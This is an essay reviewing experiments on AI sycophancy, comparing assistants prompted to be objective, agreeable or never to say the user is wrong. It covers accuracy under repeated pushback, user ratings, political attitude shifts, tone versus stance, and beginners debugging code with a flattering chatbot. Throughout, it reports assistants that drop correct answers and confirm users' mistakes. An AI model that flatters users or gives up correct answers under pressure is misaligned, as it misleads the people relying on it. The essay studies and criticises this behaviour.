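Naveed and Fain told the *objective* version that its goal was "accuracy and clear thinking, not agreement or validation". It had to object to errors and poor reasoning, point out flawed assumptions even when nobody had asked, and hold its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it. The *soft-sycophantic* version had to "lead with agreement and affirmation", then raise any concerns gently. The *hard-sycophantic* version was told "Never say the user is wrong" and had to defer to users even when it had better information.

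Telling a model to be accurate doesn't give it new knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions, the objective version did no better than the others. The versions differed only when a user expressed a view or objected to an answer.

Naveed and Fain measured this with TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answers a question, and a simulated user then argues for a wrong or different answer over several turns. For example, the model might say that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, and the user would keep insisting that it does. The score is the share of 3,160 such tests in which the model's final answer is correct.

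| Result (per cent) | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after repeated pressure | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
| Correct on exam questions, no pressure | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Accepted the user's framing of a personal matter | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Cleared both parties to the same quarrel | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |
| Gave kinder feedback on work the user claimed to like (ties left out) | 65.2 | 94.7 | 91.6 | 90.4 |

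The hard-sycophantic version had changed its answer by the second recorded turn in 86 per cent of the tests. The objective version had done so in 29 per cent, so it held its position more often under pressure, but it could still revise an answer. It finished with a wrong answer in only 18 per cent of the tests, which means that in at least a tenth of them it changed its answer at some point and still ended up right, either because it changed back or because its first answer had been wrong.

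Few real users will argue with an assistant for that long over a fact. Under milder pressure, when the user only suggested a wrong answer, the hard-sycophantic version switched to an incorrect answer 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for the objective version. When the user questioned a correct answer, the figures were 15.4 and 4.2 per cent. The 8.7 per cent in the table therefore measures what the hard-sycophantic version does when a user insists, and most of its ordinary answers would be about as accurate as another assistant's.

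The default version was already quite agreeable. On three sets of questions with two possible answers, it chose the one that matched the user's stated view between 72 and 80 per cent of the time (50 per cent would be neutral). It was also the most responsive of the four versions when a user claimed to like a piece of work, though the two flattering versions may have had less room to become kinder. But on the test that presents a quarrel from both sides, the default cleared both parties of blame about half as often as the 11 older models in *ELEPHANT* on average.

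### What people thought of the objective version

For the policy discussions, Naveed and Fain recruited 200 people living in the United States and randomly assigned each to one version. Half used chatbots every day. They discussed three proposals with the assistant: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants sent an average of 3.4 messages per conversation.

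A warehouse manager might argue that a four-day week would pay for itself because rested staff make fewer mistakes. The hard-sycophantic version would agree and add more reasons. The objective version might ask who would load the lorries on Fridays, and point out that she has assumed fewer mistakes would make up for the lost hours. Neither reply is false, and she cannot tell which assistant would stick to a correct answer if she challenged it.

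After each discussion, participants rated on five-point scales how respectfully the assistant had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were with the conversation. The table shows how much lower the objective version scored than each of the others, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The estimates adjust for the topic and for participants' initial opinion, confidence and familiarity with the topic.

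| Objective version compared with | Respect | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | −0.78 (−1.03 to −0.53) | −0.64 (−0.90 to −0.39) | −0.52 (−0.78 to −0.25) |
| Soft-sycophantic | −0.71 (−0.97 to −0.44) | −0.47 (−0.76 to −0.18) | Not given |
| Hard-sycophantic | −0.81 (−1.06 to −0.56) | −0.52 (−0.81 to −0.22) | Not given |

These are large differences for a five-point scale, but the objective version's average ratings were still between 3.6 and 3.8, where 3 is neutral and 4 means "agree". The default averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust.

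Naveed and Fain call this the "accuracy-approval gap", because the version that best kept to correct answers under pressure got the lowest ratings. They add that participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The study measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and nobody who rated the assistants had watched one abandon a correct answer. Truthfulness was the most common request in the PRISM instructions, but those participants did not rate these assistants. To find out whether people would accept less accuracy in return for agreement, researchers would have to show them both in the same conversation.

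The instructions changed the assistant's style as well as its readiness to disagree. Naveed and Fain told the objective version to skip unnecessary praise and to stop once it had made its point, while they told both flattering versions to be warm. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of style. Other researchers had separated the two in an earlier experiment by varying tone and stance independently. Brevity alone might have put the objective version at a disadvantage, since reply length was the feature most strongly linked to ratings in the PRISM data.

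I also suspect that the instruction to point out flaws unasked caused much of the assistant's poor ratings. It gives the assistant a reason to find fault with any argument for or against a four-day week, even a good one. A participant who makes a sensible case and gets a list of gaps in reply could fairly say that the assistant didn't show her view much respect. An assistant that objected only to clear mistakes would have objected far less, and might have been rated very differently.

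The results are also limited to ratings of respect, trust and satisfaction. The questionnaire included other questions, about whether the conversation had helped people think more deeply, whether the assistant had considered several perspectives fairly, and whether it had encouraged them to consider views other than their own. An assistant that objects might do well on those questions.

### More flattery brought no higher ratings

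The default scored about as well as the two flattering versions, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between them on any of the three ratings. We can estimate the gaps by subtracting one row of the table above from another.

| Compared with the default | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-sycophantic | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Hard-sycophantic | +0.03 | −0.12 |

Three of the four estimates are slightly negative. With about 50 people per version, each estimate is uncertain by roughly a quarter of a point either way, so the study can't rule out a small benefit from extra flattery. The default's ratings were also close to the top of the scale, so the flattering versions could not have scored much higher.

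Still, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the more an assistant agrees with people, the more they reward it. Accuracy under pressure was 60 per cent for the default version and 9 per cent for the hard-sycophantic one, but approval was nearly the same. The gap in approval was entirely between the objective version and the other three. Like the results of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and the choice study, this makes sense if people enjoy some affirmation but get little from any beyond what default assistants already give.

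If that is right, even a developer who cares only about ratings has no reason to make a default assistant more flattering. This study can't show whether the developer could make it less flattering without lowering its ratings, because the objective version differs from the default in at least three ways (more objections, less praise, shorter replies) and the study included no version in between.

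Familiarity might also explain part of the pattern. Most participants used chatbots at least several times a week, so they probably expected a manner closer to the default's than to the objective version's. People might get used to the objective version's manner, but the three-week study in which participants kept one assistant gives little reason to expect its ratings to reach the default's.

### What happened to people's opinions

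Participants changed their opinion rating in 36 to 39 per cent of discussions, whichever version they had, but the direction of the changes differed. With the default version, people ended up with a stronger opinion in 28 per cent of discussions and with a weaker or opposite one in about 9 per cent. With the objective version, the figures were 19 and 17 per cent. These are raw percentages, but they suggest that people listened to the objective version even though they didn't much enjoy it.

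People's confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the average rise did not differ significantly between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version (roughly 20) and 3.6 per cent with the default (roughly 5). After adjustment, the odds of a fall were 5.1 times as high with the objective version, but this estimate is imprecise (interval 1.9 to 13.6). The test across all four versions also narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested (*p* = 0.056).

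The hard-sycophantic version came second, with falls in 9.7 per cent of discussions. It's odd that an assistant told never to contradict anyone left more people doubting than the default did. With so few cases, this may be chance. Some participants may also have found so much agreement suspicious.

A fall in confidence isn't a harm in itself. If the warehouse manager had never thought about Fridays, she ought to be less sure of her argument after someone mentions them. She might be grateful later, when her boss asks about Fridays too, but a satisfaction rating given straight after the conversation wouldn't reflect that.

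### Feedback on two emails

People should find it easier to recognise a useful objection when they have asked for criticism. In the second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote each first draft alone, got at least two rounds of comments from one of the four versions, and revised it themselves. Naveed and Fain forbade every version to rewrite the email. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 using the marking guide for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. It wasn't told which version had given the comments or whether a draft was first or final.

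| Version | Average gain in score | Average words added | Final score compared with default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.34 | 14.7 | +0.03 (−0.13 to 0.18) |
| Default | 0.29 | 8.9 | |
| Soft-sycophantic | 0.32 | 6.7 | +0.04 (−0.12 to 0.20) |
| Hard-sycophantic | 0.24 | 8.8 | +0.04 (−0.11 to 0.19) |

The last column adjusts for the quality of the first draft, so its order may differ from that of the raw gains. People who had worked with the objective version added about eight more words than those with the soft-sycophantic one (interval 2.8 to 13.7). No other difference in length was clear, and a broader measure of how much people changed their drafts showed no significant difference.

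The stricter feedback made people do slightly more work, but the extra words did not produce detectably better emails. The intervals rule out an advantage of more than about a fifth of a point for the objective version over the default, which is small when the grader could only award whole and half points.

The email tasks were easy, though. Nearly two-thirds of the participants rated their English as advanced, and a complaint about headphones is hard to get badly wrong. The instructions also listed everything each email had to contain, so even a flattering assistant could point out that the writer had forgotten to ask about extra costs. Naveed and Fain also told all four versions of the assistant to identify problems and explain how to fix them, which probably made their comments on the emails more alike than their conversations about policy. A manuscript with a weak central argument would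 have been a harder test, because useful feedback would have meant telling the author that the argument was weak.

Naveed and Fain did not ask participants in the email study what they thought of the assistant, so the study doesn't measure approval. Those answers would have been useful, because people who request feedback have invited criticism and may resent the objective version less than people who were explaining their opinions.

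### Political conversations with agreeing and disagreeing chatbots

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, chose topics that many Americans feel strongly about, whereas few people feel strongly about single-use plastics. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. The work was still a preprint when Naveed and Fain cited it in 2026.

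*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their view, others with one told to question it, and others with the default chatbot. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly even.

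People consistently preferred the agreeing chatbots to the disagreeing ones and chose to interact with them. They also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, so they may be mistaking agreement for accuracy rather than seeking agreement itself. For example, someone who supports gun control will think a chatbot is giving her the facts if it lists the evidence for gun control, but that it has an agenda if it lists the evidence against it.

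She would be partly right that the disagreeing chatbot was biased, since it was told to challenge whatever she believed. But she would be wrong to think the agreeing chatbot wasn't, because it was just as one-sided. Like the quiz rater who values only correctness, she may favour agreement without wanting flattery. The comparison again lacks a chatbot that tried to be fair, so we can't tell how biased people would have found one.

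*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking to the agreeing chatbot also raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group and, according to Rathje and colleagues, lowered certainty as well.

Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in average confidence between their versions, but the two results may not conflict. A rise of 4 percentage points would be about 0.16 points on their five-point scale, and a study with 50 people per group could easily miss that. They also had no control group that talked about something else, so every participant spent a few minutes defending an opinion, which may be enough to make people more confident in it.

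Rathje and colleagues had expected the default chatbot to make people more extreme. Iyer reports that it had no significant effect and takes this to mean that it did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot in that experiment. That's plausible for gun control, because developers have reason to keep a model neutral on that subject. If Iyer is right, the default chatbot's agreeableness would depend on the subject, so it might flatter people about their poems and still be fairly even-handed about their politics.

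The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested which effects of sycophancy come from the facts a chatbot supplies and which come from its validation. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disputed what people said. People who heard agreement ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who heard disagreement, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. How much people enjoyed the conversation, however, depended on whether the chatbot validated what they said.

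The most useful result in the paper is that people liked being validated, but it was one-sided facts that made them more extreme. A chatbot could in principle acknowledge why someone cares about gun control and still give her the evidence on both sides. It remains to be seen whether people would enjoy that mixture as much, because Rathje and colleagues tested validation together with one-sided facts, and one-sided facts alone are hard to deliver without appearing to take the person's side.

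*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think they might. British participants talked aloud about feminism with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model either had no assigned position or was told to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, or that it had gone too far. The study had 616 participants, including a control group who only recorded their own views. Opinions moved towards whichever position the model held. They moved further when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and they also moved in that direction when it had no assigned position.

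A language model then classified nearly all the transcripts as sycophantic, including many in which GPT-4o argued against the participant. In those, GPT-4o would soften its objections or praise a point before disputing it. Sycophancy was not associated with how far people's opinions moved, but it was associated with how they experienced the conversation. There were few conversations without sycophancy for comparison, and Frantzi and colleagues did not control how sycophantic the model was. Their result agrees with the third experiment on politics, but the evidence is weaker.

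Averages may also hide people who react badly to disagreement. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from a political stance. The chatbots shifted attitudes overall, and people with moderate views who were open to other arguments seemed easiest to convince. Some people with more extreme views appeared to hold them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. This comes from reading the conversations, and the paper presents it as a prediction for others to test. If the prediction is right, contradiction would be least effective on the people who are most certain of their views.

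## Whether the objection is to the disagreement or to its tone

Suppose a cook tells an assistant that searing a steak seals in the juices, and the assistant replies, "No, that's a myth." If she gives the reply a low rating, she may dislike being contradicted, or she may dislike the abruptness. In the second case, she would have been glad to hear that searing improves the flavour but doesn't keep the juice in. The difference matters to developers because they can make an assistant less abrupt without making it less honest.

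*Polite But Boring?* (2026), which compared styles of chatbot feedback, reports objections to both the disagreement and its tone. One participant found it "strange they were questioning my decision not to vote", and another "did not need a lesson on spending". Others called the chatbot "snarky" or "rude", and one wrote, "Offering better choices is one thing, offering them with that attitude was new." These comments don't show how common each objection is. Researchers have to vary stance and tone separately to find that out.

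### Agreement with and without compliments

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied stance and tone separately in a study of 224 people, who each discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots were *adaptive*, moving towards whatever view the participant expressed. The other two were *consistent* and kept presenting both the benefits and the risks. One chatbot of each kind was complimentary and enthusiastic, and the other was neutral and factual. If a participant worried about safety, the complimentary adaptive chatbot might call this "a very thoughtful concern", while the neutral consistent one would say that researchers see both benefits and risks.

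The consistent chatbots were balanced and were not meant to contradict anyone, although someone who is sure that self-driving cars are dangerous may feel contradicted when she hears about their safety record. The experiment therefore compares agreement with balance, and compliments with plain speech.

The authenticity score is based on how much participants thought the chatbot was artificial, insincere or pretending to please them, and a high score means they mostly didn't think so. The reactance score combined feelings such as irritation with a tendency to look for flaws in the replies. Both scores appear to run from 1 to 7.

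| Stance | Authenticity, complimentary | Authenticity, neutral | Reactance, both tones together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3.55 | 4.09 | 2.09 |
| Consistent | 4.03 | 3.71 | 2.75 |

Adapting to the participant lowered authenticity by 0.48 points when the chatbot was complimentary but raised it by 0.38 when the chatbot was neutral. The 0.86-point difference between these effects is statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), but judging by the published standard errors, neither effect is clearly different from zero by itself. The data therefore support the claim that praise changes how people see agreement better than they support any claim about the complimentary or the neutral chatbot alone.

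Sun and Wang suggest that the interaction occurs because people take a single friendly signal at face value. If the chatbot agrees in a neutral tone, the user assumes the evidence is on her side, but if it also praises her insight, she begins to suspect it is trying to please her and discounts the agreement too.

Participants' comments fit this account. Twenty-six people who had talked to the complimentary adaptive chatbot, probably close to half of that group, were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot had agreed with him in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was making good points. However, the experiment did not measure whether people suspected a motive before they lost faith in the chatbot. The authenticity questions are also directly about pretending to please, so a low score partly measures the same suspicion.

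### What happened to trust

Sun and Wang conclude that adapting reduced trust when the chatbot was complimentary and increased it when the chatbot was neutral. The evidence for this is indirect, because they don't report average trust for the four chatbots. They used mediation analysis, multiplying the estimated effect of a chatbot's behaviour on its perceived authenticity by how closely authenticity went with trust. By this estimate, adapting was 0.16 points worse for trust in the chatbot's competence when it was complimentary than when it was neutral (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.37, on a 7-point scale). The estimates for emotional trust and for willingness to keep using the chatbot were similar, but their published intervals are much narrower than their standard errors imply.

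Reactance also affected trust. People felt less reactance towards the adaptive chatbots, and Sun and Wang estimate that this raised trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.25 points. For the complimentary chatbot, the loss of trust from seeming inauthentic works out at only about 0.09 points. The two figures come from separate analyses, so we can't simply add them. But flattering agreement seems to have made people less irritated as well as more suspicious, so it may not have reduced trust overall.

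The reactance results are this experiment's best evidence that stance matters apart from tone. Balance irritated people a little more than agreement did, while compliments made no significant difference. But hearing both sides hardly made people angry, and even the consistent chatbots scored only 2.75, near the bottom of the scale.

The four chatbots were also less distinct than their labels would lead a reader to expect. People rated how much the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, and gave the adaptive ones 4.58 out of 7 and the consistent ones 4.01. One man praised his chatbot because it "pleasantly countered my statements", although he had the complimentary adaptive version. In a sample conversation, the complimentary consistent chatbot told a sceptic of self-driving cars that he was "absolutely right" about human judgement. Sun and Wang acknowledge that their neutral replies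 were also more formal, so some of the effect of praise may be due to chattiness. The effects might have been larger if the chatbots had differed more.

### Arguing against people's strongest views

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) tested disagreement more directly. In two preregistered experiments with a total of 1,035 American adults, chatbots argued against people's most extreme political views. Participants first rated their positions on gun regulation, energy policy, the budget deficit and American involvement in the war in Ukraine. They then explained their view on the issue where they were furthest from the middle and exchanged at least six messages about it with a chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

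All the political chatbots presented counterarguments, but they did so in different ways:

- The *unreceptive* chatbot was firm and direct, and avoided phrases that signal openness to the other person's view.
- The *receptive* chatbot acknowledged what the participant had said, hedged its claims and avoided flatly negating the participant's points. Only the first experiment included it.
- The *listening* chatbot did the same, and also ended each message with a question about the participant's thinking.

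A control group had a pleasant chat with a chatbot about firefighters.

How the chatbot argued made no detectable difference to how far people changed their minds. Hruschka and Appel measured extremity as the distance from the middle of an 11-point scale, so it could range from 0 to 5. Across both experiments, the unreceptive and listening chatbots each reduced extremity by roughly a third of a point compared with the firefighter chat (*d* = 0.28 and 0.27). The first experiment found no significant difference in extremity between its four groups, so this result depends on combining the two experiments.

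The chatbot's manner of arguing affected people's willingness to talk to it again, which was much higher for the listening chatbot than for the unreceptive one (*d* = 1.35). With a difference that large, a random person from the listening group would be more willing than a random person from the unreceptive group about 83 per cent of the time.

We can approximate the group averages in the second experiment, which had 527 participants, from the coefficients of its mediation analyses. All three scales run from 1 to 7.

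| How people rated the chatbot | Unreceptive | Listening | Firefighter chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to talk to it again | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Thought it open to learning from others | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Felt mutual warmth | 3.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

By these estimates, people were as willing to return to a chatbot that had argued against their most extreme political opinion as to one that had chatted pleasantly about firefighters. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't stand contradiction. The estimates also imply that the unreceptive chatbot's arguments worked about as well as the receptive one's, even though people had little wish to use it again.

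Compared with the unreceptive version, the listening chatbot also made participants feel warmer towards humans who disagreed with them on the issue (*d* = 0.55 on a scale from cold to warm) and somewhat more willing to talk to such a person (*d* = 0.29). Participants copied their chatbot's manner, so those with the listening one acknowledged and hedged more in their own messages.

None of the political chatbots agreed with the participant, so the experiments can't show how much higher a listening chatbot that took the user's side might have scored. The firefighter chat is only a rough substitute, because a pleasant conversation about something else is not the same as support for one's view on gun control. We also can't tell which part of the listening chatbot's behaviour people liked, because in the second experiment it differed from the unreceptive one in its hedging, acknowledgements and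 questions all at once.

Some of these habits also change what the chatbot says, as well as how it says it. "Some studies suggest the law might not reduce shootings" is gentler than "the law won't reduce shootings", but it is also a weaker claim. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* similarly mixes tone with content. Phrases such as "I disagree" and "that's incorrect" lower a reply's receptiveness score, so a reply that kindly but plainly tells the cook she is wrong loses points. People may therefore have liked the listening chatbot partly because it disagreed less. The equal effect on opinions makes this less likely to be the full explanation, since a chatbot that had dropped most of its argument should have changed fewer minds.

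### Softened objections in spoken conversations

Frantzi and colleagues' study of spoken conversations about feminism adds some weaker evidence. A language model labelled a conversation sycophantic if GPT-4o agreed outright, or if it softened and deflected its objections so much that the participant's view went effectively unchallenged. The label therefore mixes stance and tone, although there was plenty of softened disagreement in the conversations where GPT-4o had a position to defend.

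After sycophantic conversations, people felt the model was more aligned with them (by 2.65 points), felt better about the conversation (1.90) and found it more persuasive (1.70). Telling the model to argue that feminism had gone too far lowered perceived alignment by 1.07 points and positive feeling by 0.76, relative to giving it no position. By these estimates, people's ratings were more closely related to whether the model was sycophantic than to the position it defended.

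Frantzi and colleagues report that sycophancy mattered more for perceived alignment when the model had a position to defend. They interpret this as sycophancy making up for disagreement, which is plausible. But the published rates imply that about 40 of the 452 conversations were not labeled sycophantic, and only about three of those came from the group in which the model had no assigned position, so the comparison is weak evidence. Friendly participants may also have drawn friendlier replies from the model and given higher ratings regardless of those replies.

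The model that argued against feminism may have received lower ratings mainly because it often ignored participants' reasons, rather than because of its disagreement or tone. It engaged with the reasons of participants who disagreed with it only 24.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. A user who explains her reasons and gets a change of subject has a fair complaint, even if the reply is polite. Many complaints about contradiction could be of this kind, since a user learns nothing from an objection that ignores her argument.

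### How much of the dislike comes from tone

In the live chats about quarrels, both assistants had to be polite, so tone was roughly constant, and validation added 0.61 points to people's intention to return on a 7-point scale. In Hruschka and Appel's second experiment, both political chatbots disagreed with users, and willingness to return was about 2.8 points higher for the one that listened. The difference due to tone was more than four times the difference due to stance.

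That ratio is much too crude to apply to ordinary assistants. The unreceptive chatbot was instructed to avoid every sign of openness, and few companies would release anything like it. People may also expect opposition when they argue about gun control but not when they describe a falling-out with a sister. Even so, the comparison makes it unlikely that contradiction alone causes most of the strong dislike people show for disagreeable assistants. The vignettes about quarrels support this, since most of the preference for validation disappeared when both replies were warm.

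The best evidence for the opposite view is that people partly interpret agreement as warmth. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) gave 1,000 people a model with an extrovert or introvert personality that took either an affirmative or a critical position on the topic. On average, participants found the affirmative and critical models equally warm and satisfying. But they found a model warmer if it supported their own opinion (a correlation of 0.26), and they tended to be more satisfied with it. Matching the participant's opinion mattered more for satisfaction than matching their personality.

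A user who complains that an assistant was cold may partly be reacting to its disagreement. A cook might find "No, that's a myth" abrupt but "Yes, that's right" friendly, although both replies are equally short. This makes users' descriptions of tone unreliable, and it weakens the case that users object to tone wherever the evidence comes from comments or ratings of warmth. It is less of a problem for Hruschka and Appel's results, because all their political chatbots disagreed.

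The low ratings of the accuracy-first assistant in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* could reflect an objection to either its disagreement or its tone. Its users felt less respected but kept talking for just as long, averaging 3.57 exchanges per discussion compared with 3.38 for users of the default assistant. The length of their discussions is weak evidence, since some of them may have kept talking only to defend themselves.

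These experiments suggest that tone accounts for most of the strong dislike of disagreement, and that a smaller preference for agreement remains even when the assistant is polite. The first conclusion is less certain than the second, because no experiment has yet tested both clear agreement and clear contradiction in both a respectful and a curt tone.

### An experiment that would separate them

Such an experiment would need four replies to each claim: courteous agreement, curt agreement, courteous disagreement and curt disagreement. The usual shortcut is to compare only courteous agreement and curt disagreement. Invented ratings out of 5 show why this isn't enough.

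| What the user dislikes | Courteous, agrees | Courteous, disagrees | Curt, agrees | Curt, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any contradiction | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Any curtness | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only curt contradiction | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

All three users rate the courteous agreeing reply 4 and the curt disagreeing one 3, so the shortcut can't distinguish the users, but the two middle columns can. A developer could satisfy the users in the second and third rows just by making the assistant more polite, but would have to choose between honesty and approval for the user in the first row.

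The researchers should settle the content of each reply before adding any tone. For the cook, every disagreeing reply would contain the same statement, that searing doesn't seal in the juices, with the same explanation and no hedging. The courteous version would add that many cooks learned the rule and that searing does improve the flavour, while the curt one would add an equally long remark without any warmth. The researchers would do better to write both versions in advance than to train one model to be warm and another to be cold, because training a model for warmth can also make it less accurate. They should also leave praise for the user out of both versions or vary it separately, since Sun and Wang's results suggest that people react to compliments differently depending on whether the assistant agrees.

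People with no opinion on the claims should rate whether the replies differ as intended, because participants tend to hear agreement as warmth. Researchers could follow *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which scored agreement and flattery on separate 9-point scales and checked a language model's scores against those of human research assistants. They could also use the guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* if they left out its penalty for explicit disagreement and kept its separate score for contempt, insults and scolding. A courteous contradiction should score high on disagreement and close to zero on hostility.

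The experiment would need a much larger sample than most in this field. It would take about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction half the size of Sun and Wang's, assuming the same spread of answers. The experiment could use fewer people if each rated replies to several of their own beliefs. It should also include a reply that takes no position, to show whether people enjoy agreement or dislike contradiction. Some claims should be ones on which the user is right, to show whether people forgive a polite assistant for being wrong.

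Participants should rate each reply twice, before and after they learn the correct answer. If a participant marks down a polite correction at first but not once she knows it was true, she doubted the assistant rather than resented it. If she still marks down a curt version of the same correction, she objects to its tone.

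## Tasks with a right answer, where false agreement costs the user

Most participants in the experiments so far lost nothing when an assistant wrongly agreed with them. An assistant may be wrong to tell someone that she handled a quarrel well, but nothing during the study will show it. In a quiz, a puzzle or a programming task, false agreement can leave her with the wrong answer, and researchers can measure how much worse she does. They can also see whether she notices, and whether she still likes the assistant afterwards.

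### An assistant that agrees with every guess

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions hard enough to make help worthwhile, such as which month Napoleon died in. For each question, participants wrote down an answer, could check it with an assistant, and then gave a final answer. They had to use the assistant for the first question but not for the other two, and they were not allowed to look anything up. Half used the standard ChatGPT of the time, and half used a customised version told to agree with whatever they said.

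If a participant guesses that Napoleon died in August, the standard assistant should tell her that he died in May, while the customised one would tell her that August is right.

Of the 50 people with the standard assistant, 47 used it for all three questions and followed its answers, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeing assistant. On questionnaires completed before and after the task, trust rose in the standard group and fell in the agreeing group, though no item in the agreeing group moved by more than one point on a five-point scale.

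*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found the reverse, with people trusting the validating assistant more and being more inclined to return to it. One reason may be that Carro's participants wanted a fact they knew they lacked, so an assistant that repeated their guess was useless to them, whereas someone describing a quarrel may find some comfort in agreement. Carro also compared agreement with an assistant that usually knew the answer, while the quarrel experiments compared it with one that blamed the user.

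People who guess have some idea of how likely they are to be right. A user who makes three wild guesses and is told each time that she is right has good reason to doubt the assistant, even without an answer key.

The gap between 47 and 29 is hard to interpret. Following the agreeing assistant only meant keeping one's own answer, so many of those who didn't "trust" it had probably just stopped consulting it, perhaps because they thought it pointless rather than dishonest. Carro also rejected 70 other submissions, some because the customised assistant had malfunctioned and given accurate answers, a filter that applied only to the agreeing group. Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated, so people may have disliked its manner as much as its content.

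### Whether seeing the answer makes the difference

To test whether people distrusted the agreement itself or the wrong information it produced, Carro told half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among users of the agreeing assistant, self-reported trust fell significantly if they saw the answers (*p* = 0.0016) but not if they didn't (*p* = 0.26). This suggests that users penalise false agreement when they can see the error. It would explain why people liked validation in quarrels, where they had no verdict to check it against, and why shoppers rated a misleading chatbot lower once they learned what they had bought.

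People's behaviour fits this explanation less well. Sixteen of those who never saw the answers used and followed the agreeing assistant throughout, which leaves 13 among those who did see them. If each half had 25 people, the rates were 64 and 52 per cent, and a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

Fifteen of those 16 people also called the replies unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because the assistant tended to agree with them. They had noticed the agreement without seeing any errors, but kept using the assistant. Perhaps asking it took little effort. Only two of the people who had the agreeing assistant and no answers were positive about it. One wrote that "it was nice to make me believe in my answer".

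So users may not need to see the errors if the agreement is blatant enough. A harder test would pair a subtler assistant with people who believe their own mistakes.

### Beginners repairing a machine-learning model

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two programs to repair, each with four planted errors. One program trained a model to identify people with high incomes, and the other trained a model to judge the quality of wine. In the income data, for instance, other people outnumbered high earners ten to one, so a model could be right most of the time and still miss many of the high earners.

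Each student repaired one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Another model with access to the solutions read the student's messages and gave the chatbot a list of the student's misconceptions. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to validate the student's beliefs anyway. The other had no instructions about agreement and usually corrected the mistakes. This made it more like a tutor with the answers at hand than an ordinary assistant, which would have to spot the misconceptions itself.

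Before they began, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the code, and Bo and colleagues encouraged them to ask about those ideas. In pilot sessions, the two chatbots had behaved alike when students asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", because such questions gave the sycophantic one little to agree with. The results therefore apply to people who bring a theory to the assistant, and someone who asks an open question may be safer.

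After 10 to 15 minutes, Bo and colleagues measured how much of the performance gap between the broken model and the fully repaired one each student had closed. Students with the less sycophantic chatbot closed 49 per cent of the gap on average. Those with the sycophantic one closed 5 per cent, which was not significantly better than no improvement. Results varied very widely, and some students must have made their model worse. In the email-writing study, where the task was much easier, stricter feedback made no detectable difference to quality.

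The students also rated 12 statements about each program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after using the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot moved their confidence towards the truth, mainly on points where they had started out wrong. The sycophantic one did not significantly change those mistaken beliefs. It did less damage among students who used AI chatbots often, though 24 people are too few for that result to be very reliable.

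The students acted on advice from the misleading, sycophantic chatbot about as often as on advice from the corrective one, and they brought misconceptions to both at similar rates. They over-relied on the sycophantic chatbot in about 47 per cent of their work, compared with 3 per cent for the corrective one. Part of that gap comes from the definition, because Bo and colleagues counted over-reliance only if the chatbot had confirmed a misconception, which the corrective one rarely did. The similar overall reliance is more informative, because it means that students had not learned to be wary.

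Their ratings were consistent with this, showing no significant difference in how helpful, reliable or enjoyable students found the two chatbots, although a study this small would probably miss a modest one. In interviews, seven students described a difference related to agreement, five noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 noticed nothing. Students who used chatbots often were no more likely than the rest to notice the sycophancy.

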